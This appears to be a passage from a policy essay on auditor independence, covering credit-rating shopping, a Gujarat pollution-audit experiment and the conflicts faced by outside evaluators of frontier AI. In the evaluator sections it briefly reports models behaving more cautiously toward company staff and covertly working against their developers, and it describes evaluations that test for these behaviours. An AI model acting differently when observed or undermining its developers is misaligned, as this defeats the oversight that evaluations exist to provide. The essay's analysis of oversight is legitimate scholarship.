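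The government had more success under older law. In 2013 the Justice Department sued S&P, alleging that its business relationships with investment banks had influenced its ratings. S&P settled in February 2015 for $1.375 billion. The settlement does not prove the allegation, but a penalty of this size should make any agency more careful. However, it came about eight years after the mortgage ratings collapsed, and many of the people who issued them had probably left the agency by then.

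### The proposal to assign agencies to deals

Senator Al Franken proposed an amendment in 2010 under which a board, rather than the arranger, would have chosen the agency that produced the first rating of each structured product. The arranger would still have paid, but it could not have punished a strict agency by hiring another. In the earlier calculation, this reduces *q*, the chance of losing the client after a bad report.

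The Senate approved the amendment, but the final Dodd-Frank Act replaced it with a study. Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains that after the study, the SEC had to set up an assignment system unless it found an alternative that would serve investors better. The law set no deadline for this.

The SEC's December 2012 report considered an assignment system, changes to the website programme, and new ways of paying agencies that would reward accuracy, according to Orrick, another law firm. The report made no firm choice among them and proposed a public roundtable, which took place in May 2013. The SEC never adopted an assignment system. The statute had left the decision to the SEC, which was not convinced, and nothing forced it to act after the roundtable.

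The idea itself is also open to doubt. An agency that receives work whatever it does has less reason to inflate ratings for the arranger, but also less reason to work hard. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that shopping inflates ratings but argues that removing the incentive to inflate them would not by itself make them accurate. To encourage accuracy, the board could give more work to agencies whose past ratings had predicted defaults well, but it would need enough defaults to compare them, and AAA bonds rarely default in good years. A field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, has tested assignment directly.

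### What stayed the same after the reforms

Issuers still choose and pay the agencies. Years after the roundtable, a committee advising the SEC suggested letting bondholders vote to ratify the issuer's choice, according to the Structured Finance Association, a trade group. Smaller agencies have won a large share of the market for rating mortgage securities, which gives arrangers more agencies to shop among.

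Agencies also still depart from their models. In 2020, about 8 per cent of the AAA tranches of CDOs made from company loans did not meet S&P's modelling criteria, according to reported values. Some of these tranches may have met the criteria before the pandemic weakened the borrowers. The share was far smaller than the mismatch that Griffin and Tang found before the 2008 financial crisis, but the two measures are not directly comparable.

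### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI developers and vendors can shop for favorable assessments much as bond issuers shop for ratings. A vendor could hire three testing firms under confidential contracts and publish only the best report. By the arithmetic above, the published result would be inflated even if all three firms were honest. Buyers could correct for this only if the vendor disclosed every assessment it commissioned, including those it ended early.

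Vendors can exploit published tests in the same way as the free rating software. A vendor can run a test privately and adjust its system until it passes. It may also run someone else's test on its own system and benefit from the tester's reputation. Raji and colleagues cite the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which claimed complete accuracy for every demographic group under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. A test that the vendor has not seen in advance is harder to game.

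The SEC's ban on agencies rating what they advised on could also apply to AI certification. An assessor could still tell a vendor that its customer-service agent leaked another customer's order in 6 of 100 attempts, but if the assessor rewrote the agent's instructions, someone else would have to certify it. AIUC, which helps companies fix gaps before it tests their agents, would have to give up one of those jobs. A consultancy would not be allowed to certify a system it had installed.

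The comparison is weaker here because it is harder to find out whether an assessment of an AI system was right. A default is a public event with a date, and it means much the same for every bond. Baghai and Becker had 706 observations followed by a default, which let them test whether the higher ratings were deserved. They also had several ratings of the same company on a common scale. Most AI systems receive one assessment at most, in words that another assessor might use differently. A vendor can also replace the model behind an AI product overnight, whereas a pool of mortgages changes fairly slowly after the sale.

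Investors could check ratings against defaults, but they learned too late that the ratings on mortgage CDOs were too high. The CDOs looked safe while house prices rose, then failed at around the same time. Investors at least had their own money at risk and could refuse to buy, whereas a job applicant seldom has any say in which software an employer uses.

AI failures such as leaked records or self-driving car crashes can be counted if companies have to report them, but other failures go unnoticed. When a hiring tool wrongly rejects a good applicant, she goes to work elsewhere, and neither she nor the employer learns of the mistake. An employer could find out by hiring a small random sample of the people its tool rejects and comparing their work with that of the people it recommends. The employer would make a few poor hires but would get something closer to a default rate.

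## The Gujarat experiment on who pays the auditor

A trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat tested an idea much like Senator Franken's plan for rating agencies. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compared factories that chose and paid their own auditors with factories that were assigned auditors at random, paid from a common fund.

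### An audit system that nobody trusted

Gujarat's High Court ordered the audits in 1996, after farmers sued the state government over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, helped pay for the trial.) Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

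The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

But the factory chose the auditor and negotiated the price. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, although the work at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. For 24,000 rupees, some auditors were probably not taking all the samples. Before the trial, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

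### What the researchers changed

The trial covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. It ran for two years, 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes at once:

- Random assignment: the researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use it.
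- A central pool: the auditor's pay came from money raised for the study instead of from the plant.
- A fixed fee: each audit paid 45,000 rupees whatever it found, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Repeat measurements: staff from engineering colleges returned without warning to check a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.

In the second year, the researchers added a bonus for accuracy. They ranked auditors by how far their readings differed from the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

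Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also took repeat readings at some plants under the old system. The auditors there did not know that anyone would check their work.

### How much the reports and the pollution changed

The plants emitted several pollutants with different units and limits, so the researchers expressed each reading in standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. Under the old system, auditors' readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the repeat readings. For one common measure of organic pollution in water, that gap would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit.

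| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings compared with repeat readings | 0.30 standard deviations too low | About 0.09 too low |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29 per cent | About 5 per cent |
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | 73 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Repeat particulate readings just under the limit | 19 per cent | 14 per cent |

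"Just under" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Readings clustered in this range under the old system, which suggests that auditors invented numbers that would pass without attracting attention. The new system reduced the average gap by about 70 per cent and false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent.

These changes do not seem to have come from recruiting more honest auditors. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new system. A comparison of these firms' reports with the repeat readings pointed the same way but was too imprecise to be conclusive.

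About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mainly because waste water was cleaner. Air pollution fell slightly, but this could have been due to chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, the research network that took part in the trial, reports an overall reduction of 28 per cent. But the share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could also have been due to chance.

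The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and they were the most likely to be punished if an auditor reported honestly. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity more than 70 per cent of the time. For readings less than 50 per cent over the limit, it did so less than 10 per cent of the time. New York's bias audit law has no such penalty for a poor result, so more honest audits there might not change the tools.

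About three in ten plants in each group filed no audit in a given year. Assigning an auditor did not solve the problem of missing audits, which New York also has.

### Which of the changes mattered

The trial shows that the package worked, but not how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that they depend on one another. An auditor with a higher fee but no checks could keep the extra money and invent the readings. If the regulator checked auditors but plants still chose them, auditors known for leniency would still get work. If auditors were assigned at random but paid the old price, their fee would not cover the cost of taking samples.

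Some separate evidence suggests that the bonus itself had an effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. This was a comparison over time, so something else may have caused the jump.

In a later reform, Italy began in 2011 to assign towns' auditors at random instead of letting mayors appoint them. The change reached towns at different times, and *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) used this to compare them. Towns with randomly assigned auditors ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt. The improvement was greatest where mayors had probably had the most influence over their auditors, and it was also greater where the auditors had more expertise. This suggests that random assignment can help without the rest of Gujarat's reforms, though town finances are a less direct measure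 of honest auditing than the second chimney readings used in Gujarat.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) provides evidence on payment and familiarity from 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company. The factories made goods such as clothes, toys and electronics for international brands. The auditors looked for violations such as child labour, blocked fire exits and illegally low pay.

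Audits found an average of 6.5 violations. Auditors reported 8 per cent fewer when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid, and 4 per cent fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. These estimates compare audits of the same factory and account for improvement from one audit to the next. Teams with better-trained members reported more violations.

These effects are much smaller than Gujarat's, possibly because the brand usually decided who paid and the same company did every audit. Factories therefore had less chance than Gujarat's plants to shop for a lenient auditor. The study was not an experiment, and it had no repeat inspections to show how many violations the auditors missed. It supports rotating individual auditors, but Gujarat's three-year limit on audit firms shows that rotation is not enough when the client chooses and pays the auditor.

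### What Gujarat kept

The regulator's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but the High Court, which had created the audits, also had to agree and did not do so until 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state. J-PAL reports that factories still pay for the audit, but the price is now fixed rather than negotiated.

In January 2015, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, EPIC, announced that the new guidelines also required someone to double-check the auditors' work. Four years later, according to 3ie, officials were still reading the reports themselves and had not started repeating measurements on site. A former official said the regulator had adopted the practicable suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the delay. The state kept random assignment and fixed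 fees, but without the checks that would show whether these reforms were still working.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors. The rules forbid auditors from reviewing their own earlier work or having other contracts with the people behind the project, which would rule out side deals that New York's law apparently permits. They leave fees and the method of payment to later guidelines. One clause still mentions audits that the company itself assigns, so it is unclear how often companies will be able to choose their auditors.

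### What an AI version would need

Raji and colleagues draw on the trial in their proposals for AI audits. They see significant benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from a central fund. They also suggest an oversight board modelled on the American board that inspects company auditors. It could discipline AI auditors and decide whether to require rotation or ban them from selling other services to the companies they audit. Raji and colleagues present assignment and a central fund as alternatives, but the trial tested them only together. In summarising the trial, they attribute its results to the change in payment alone, which goes beyond what the trial showed.

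In Gujarat the researchers raised the money for the pool. A permanent AI scheme would probably need a levy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator wants 100 hiring tools assessed each year at $60,000 each, and 20 of them retested at $30,000 each. It would need $6.6 million a year, plus administrative costs. If the vendors' combined annual sales were $1.5 billion, a levy of 0.44 per cent of sales would raise the $6.6 million. A flat fee of $66,000 per tool would raise the same amount but could drive small vendors out of the market.

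The fee for each assessment also has to cover the work. Setting this fee is harder for AI than for a factory with a standard list of pollutants, because a tool that scores CVs may take days to test and an agent with access to a company's files may take months. A single price would encourage superficial tests of complicated systems, so the regulator would need several price bands.

An authority must also have the power to assign assessors. It could exclude any firm that installed the system, has other business with the vendor or lacks the necessary skills, then draw from the rest. In Gujarat, the researchers assigned plants to each firm in proportion to its number of certified teams. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business, which is likely for complicated AI systems. The EU already has a limited version of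 this power, since the European Commission will choose the assessor for a few biometric systems.

Repeat testing would deter assessors from softening reports even if the authority checked only a fraction of them. If it repeated a random fifth of all assessments, an assessor who softened five reports would face a chance of

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 per cent

that at least one came up for a repeat. This deters softening only if the second test can detect it.

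The second team must test the same version of the system, so the vendor would have to preserve the model and its instructions, settings and connected tools until that team finished. A vendor that rents its model from a developer may be unable to do this, because the developer can update or withdraw the model. The scheme would have to require developers to keep the old version available, perhaps for a few weeks.

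Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the first assessor reports that an agent leaked private data in 2 of 500 attempts, and the second finds 15 leaks in another 500. If the agent's true leak rate was the same in both tests, each of the 17 leaks was equally likely to occur in either one, and the chance of two or fewer in the first test is about 0.1 per cent, so the authority should investigate. If the second assessor had found only five leaks, the chance would be 23 per cent, which is too high to support an accusation. Repeat tests of this size would therefore detect only large distortions.

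The two teams would also need to use the same method, as Gujarat's auditors and the engineering colleges did by following standard procedures and using standard equipment. A second firm could recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratios exactly from the same data, but two honest experts trying to trick an agent may find different faults. Repeating the original questions would check the assessor's honesty, and adding new ones could reveal whether the vendor had tuned its system to the test.

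### Too few assessors to assign

The main objection is that AI has few qualified assessors. Gujarat already had dozens of certified audit firms when the trial began, and more wanted to take part than the researchers needed. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar reforms but did not adopt them, and 3ie lists the lack of an existing group of auditors as one obstacle. New York's published bias audits came from only eleven auditors. If only three firms can test a certain kind of system and two of them have worked for its vendor, a random draw can select only the third.

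Assigning unqualified firms to fill the shortage would be a poor solution, since Italy's reform worked better where auditors had more expertise. But the shortage is partly due to low pay. The trial attracted auditors because it offered better terms than the market, and a guaranteed fee might likewise persuade testing firms to train people for AI work. India's new rules let people enter the profession by passing an examination or, for a limited period, on the basis of earlier experience.

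An AI authority could begin with the kinds of AI system that enough firms can already test. It could also ask universities or public laboratories to do the repeat tests, as Gujarat did with its engineering colleges, so that private firms would not have to check one another. Duflo and colleagues expect checks to have only a weak effect while clients can still reward a lenient auditor with more work. Repeat tests alone would therefore probably do little, though they would need fewer people than assigning auditors as well.

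## Outside evaluators of frontier AI and what they depend on

Developers of frontier AI models choose which outside evaluators to invite, whereas in Gujarat software assigns auditors to factories. The developers also decide what the evaluators may see and usually read the report before the public does. Money matters less here than in the earlier cases, because some of the best-known evaluators take no payment from developers for this work. But they still need access to the developers' models, documents and staff, and will need it again for the next model.

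### Who tests frontier models

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies what AI agents can do on their own and whether they could cause harm inside the companies that build them. It seeks donations from the public. METR lists pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. These companies have also given it access and free tokens, the units of text that AI companies normally charge for.

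Apollo Research looks for signs that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release is too late, because some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally. Apollo's website also advertises a monitoring product called Watcher. If a developer that Apollo assesses bought it, Apollo would have an interest in keeping that developer as a customer as well as in keeping its access.

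Transluce is a nonprofit lab that builds tools for examining how models behave. Goodfire is a company that makes interpretability software, which helps developers study the computations inside a model.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator should own no shares in the company it assesses and not depend on it financially or operationally. The update names SecureBio, a specialist in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture among Anthropic's evaluators. Accenture and Anthropic had formed a joint business group in December 2025, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture's customers would pay it for the resulting installations, as PeopleSoft's customers paid Ernst & Young.

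Governments also test models. NAAIMES (2026), a network of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published guidance for third-party evaluators in July. Taxpayers fund these bodies, so developers cannot threaten to withdraw their fees. But Britain's AI Security Institute has tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements, so it too has needed developers' goodwill. The institute is also part of a government department that agreed with Anthropic in February 2025 to explore using Claude in public services. That tie is much weaker than a consulting contract, but a sceptic could reasonably ask about it.

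Donations let an evaluator operate without developers' fees, but they are an uncertain source of income. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for frontier developers to pay into a common fund for assessments. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, would help start the fund. This resembles Gujarat's central pool, except that no association of factories ran that pool.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

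In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators access like that of the company's own employees. METR had already begun an assessment there. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that METR's staff received company equipment and workspace.

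To estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR used an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

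The public cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

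Company auditors do not publish their working papers either, but American inspectors can check them. METR has no such inspector, so a reader who doubts its estimate can only take it on trust or disregard it.

There is some reason to trust METR, because it has published criticism of Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. One complaint was that a staff survey had a small sample and badly framed questions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

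METR's access also let it read the private version of Anthropic's August report, which differed from the public one, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The public version stated that AI had sped up research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. The public version was not false, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

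It is unclear which result Anthropic would have preferred. The assessment appeared two weeks before the company first sold shares to the public. A finding of faster progress might have pleased investors but alarmed regulators, so a biased evaluator could have overstated or understated progress. By contrast, the client in the earlier cases nearly always wanted a clean audit or a high rating.

Critics worry more about METR's social ties than its finances. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. He also objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR.

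Working inside a company could strengthen an evaluator's ties to it. Maurice Chiodo is a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that embedded auditors go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and find it harder to criticise people who are almost friends. But he also argues that auditors need access to people more than to documents, because nobody can make sense of a million files without help. An evaluator who avoids getting to know the staff may therefore learn too little to find problems.

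An embedded evaluator may also affect how the model under test behaves. Transluce reported in August that frontier models behave slightly differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to, and that they tended to give AI company employees more cautious answers. Evaluators who log in through staff accounts could therefore see better behaviour than the public does, whatever their motives.

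### The terms OpenAI offered

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, who work partly inside the company on different subjects. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements as a pilot.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
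| Goodfire | Training runs, through the model's internal computations | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |

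Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail. Transluce and its staff accept no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

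The restriction on internal-only models could hide the most important finding. Suppose Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed deception by a model the company uses only internally. Transluce could tell the Safety and Security Committee, the OpenAI Foundation board committee that receives the full report, but could not publish the result. The public would learn only about released models, which may behave better.

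Apollo's terms with OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), limit what Apollo can publish from conversations. If an engineer told Apollo that OpenAI had ignored a warning from its monitoring system, Apollo could report this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement.

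This right makes concealment more visible. A bank that hires a consultancy under a nondisclosure agreement can suppress the whole report, whereas a notice would mark any evidence OpenAI removed. But readers still cannot tell whether the evidence was removed to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment.

Goodfire's work looks more like consulting, and Mowshowitz says it resembles contract work. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and the main readers of its findings are the researchers who will use them to improve the models. Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Such contract work may make the models safer, but Goodfire would face a self-review threat if it later gave the public an opinion on a model it had helped to debug.

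OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary agreements but argues that they fall short of that pledge. Transluce likewise writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, written mostly by governance researchers, recommends continuous assessment, which would last much longer than the pilots. It also recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate disagreements.

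### What AEF-1 forbids and what it asks evaluators to disclose

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has a standard called *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It ends with a checklist that evaluators can publish with their reports. Transluce will use it to document its operating conditions at OpenAI. SecureBio also follows it and adds its own rules, such as keeping some test questions secret and not letting developers redact results to conceal unfavourable findings.

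In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman compared the standard with conflict-of-interest policies in medicine and academic publishing. He quotes Section 2.2, which sets the condition that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". He also quotes Section 2.4, which requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts clearly, including shareholdings and simultaneous jobs, but does not forbid such conflicts.

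| Tie | Treatment under AEF-1 |
|---|---|
| The developer controls the evaluator | Breaks a condition of the standard |
| A tester also works for the developer or a direct competitor | The checklist asks about it |
| A competitor owns shares in the evaluator | The evaluator must disclose it |
| A tester left the developer last year | No specific question; the general duty to disclose may apply |
| A tester is discussing a job with the developer | No specific question; the general duty may apply |
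| A donor to the evaluator owns shares in the developer | No specific question; the general duty may apply |
| The evaluator hopes to test the developer's next model | No specific question; the general duty may apply |

METR's work at Anthropic shows the difference between the checklist and the general duty. One of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, which was accurate because the evaluator did not yet work there. The checklist did not require METR to mention the talks, but METR reported them in its disclosures section. Bak-Coleman treats the "No" as a loophole and uses that section as his evidence.

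Disclosure is a weak remedy for this conflict. An evaluator who hopes to join the company within months has an obvious reason to go easy on it, and readers cannot tell which parts of the assessment that person influenced. METR could have moved the evaluator to other work. A milder option is the rule used by the American heart associations, which let panellists with a relevant tie join a discussion but not vote on the recommendations their tie affects.

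Recent employment is easier to handle. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the earlier job. Another researcher consulted for OpenAI on the risks of persuasion by AI and contributed to its safety documentation for GPT-4o, then later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model. The journal PNAS asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 could easily adopt this rule, because disclosure would not disqualify anyone.

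Bak-Coleman's example of a competitor's stake is Goodfire. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 Goodfire agreed to work inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Even a controlling stake would not violate section 2.2, which covers only control by the developer under assessment. That limit looks like an oversight, since a competitor can gain as much from a harsh report as a developer can from a lenient one.

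He also objects that AEF-1 allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Suppose a foundation owns $1 billion of a developer's shares and pays half an evaluator's budget. The evaluator can truthfully say that the developer gave it nothing, even though its largest funder would lose money if its findings lowered the share price. An evaluator cannot always find out what its donors own, but it could ask the largest ones and publish their answers.

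Future access is the hardest problem for any checklist. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so when OpenAI reads the first report, it will also be deciding how much Transluce may see in the next assessment. No fee changes hands, but Transluce needs access for its work, so that access is the business at stake (*N*) in the earlier incentive calculation. Disclosing this dependence does not reduce the pressure, but a fixed agreement covering several assessments would, as would a law giving approved evaluators a right of access.

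The evaluators have answered some of these criticisms. Bak-Coleman's first post traced the Forum's ties to the industry through billionaires, their foundations and former employees. After it appeared, people involved in the project referred him to AEF-1. METR, Apollo and Transluce answer the concern about restrictions mainly by publishing the restrictions in their announcements. METR had taken a similar position on the *Frontier Risk Report* in May. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's explanation that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could approve which non-public evidence appeared but had no editorial control.

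Bak-Coleman's examples show that evaluators have ties to AI companies, but they don't show that those ties softened the findings. METR's criticism of Anthropic is evidence against his claim that the evaluations are clearly captured. It does not completely refute him, because evaluators can publish moderate criticism while withholding criticism that would end their access.

### Independence rules for a small field

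*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, calls for more than AEF-1 does. It recommends compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and for standard contract terms, so that developers cannot shop for a lenient auditor. It also recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers in either direction, whereas the American rule for company auditors mainly covers moves from the auditor to the client. Finally, it calls for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

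Another proposal is to create a nonprofit, modelled on the US body that inspects company audits, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could also check the evidence behind a redacted report like METR's.

The proposal ranks audits by four levels of assurance. The lowest level matches the best current audits, which rely heavily on information from the company. The next requires more non-public information and a broader look at the organisation. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet do this.

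More than 40 people contributed to the proposal, including staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Epoch AI and AIUC. These organizations could gain from a larger market for audits. This does not make the recommendations wrong, and several of them, such as cooling-off periods and an outside inspector, would place burdens on the evaluators.

Cooling-off periods would run into the same shortage of experts as random assignment. Brundage and colleagues list rapidly increasing the number of auditors without losing quality among the most urgent challenges. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, and developers compete to hire the same people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 people can examine one kind of training run and 25 of them worked for a frontier developer in the past two years. A two-year ban on assessing any developer would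 leave 15 eligible. A ban limited to the former employer would exclude far fewer, though it would not cover a tester who owns a competitor's shares.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors hire subcontractors or form consortia when they lack a particular skill. A consortium could also let a former OpenAI engineer explain how a system works while a colleague without such ties decides what to conclude.

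### FrontierMath and the contract nobody could mention

Evaluators can also sell developers the test itself. In November 2024, the nonprofit research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The best models then solved about 2 per cent of them. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent. At about the same time, Epoch AI disclosed in a revision of its paper that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

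OpenAI paid for 300 of the problems and owned them. It had access to most of the problems and their solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train models on them. OpenAI's contract prevented Epoch AI from revealing the partnership until around the time of o3's announcement. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, admitted in January 2025 that the organisation should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

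Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10 per cent of the problems. OpenAI's December test had used a different version of o3, more computing power and a different set of problems. Any of these differences could explain the gap between the two results, so the gap does not show that OpenAI cheated. Epoch AI also arranged a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, which would show whether a model did much worse on problems it could not have memorised.

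Under AEF-1's approach, early disclosure would have addressed much of the problem. The mathematicians could have decided whether to take part, and readers of OpenAI's announcement would have known that the company had privileged access to the test. The confidentiality clause was therefore more damaging than the fee. Benchmarks that are expensive to write need funding, and a developer that needs difficult tests is a natural customer.

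### Scale AI, its customers and Meta

Scale AI's larger business was selling training data, such as answers written or ranked by people, to the companies whose models it evaluated, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. In 2024 it began publishing leaderboards that ranked these companies' models on private tests. In February 2025, the US government's AI safety institute chose Scale AI as its first outside evaluator.

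If a developer buys examples of good legal reasoning from Scale AI, and Scale AI then ranks the developer's model on legal questions, a high score would help sell both the model and the data. Keeping the test questions private stops other companies from training on them, but readers have to trust that Scale AI's data business does not supply anything too similar. No public evidence shows that it has.

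In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent non-voting stake in Scale AI. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta but kept his seat on Scale's board. Google and OpenAI moved to end or reduce their work with Scale, apparently because they feared that a competitor could learn about their plans from the data they ordered.

Scale AI's customers reacted quickly to a conflict that threatened their own secrets. The conflict also put its leaderboards in doubt, but that risk fell mainly on readers, who had no contract to cancel. If AEF-1 applied to a Scale AI test of a Meta model today, Scale AI would have to disclose Meta's stake. It is less clear whether the stake would count as financial control, because Meta cannot vote its shares but owns almost half the company, and few managers would ignore the wishes of such a large owner.

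### When a developer's model does the grading

People cannot read every answer in a large test, so evaluators often use an AI model to grade them. The grader may come from the company whose model is being tested. OpenAI's HealthBench, published in May 2025, contains 5,000 medical conversations, with grading criteria written by 262 doctors. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and OpenAI's o3 scored highest. OpenAI checked the grader against doctors and found that it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. Specific criteria, such as whether an answer tells the patient to call an ambulance, also leave a grader less room for favouritism than a request to pick the better answer.

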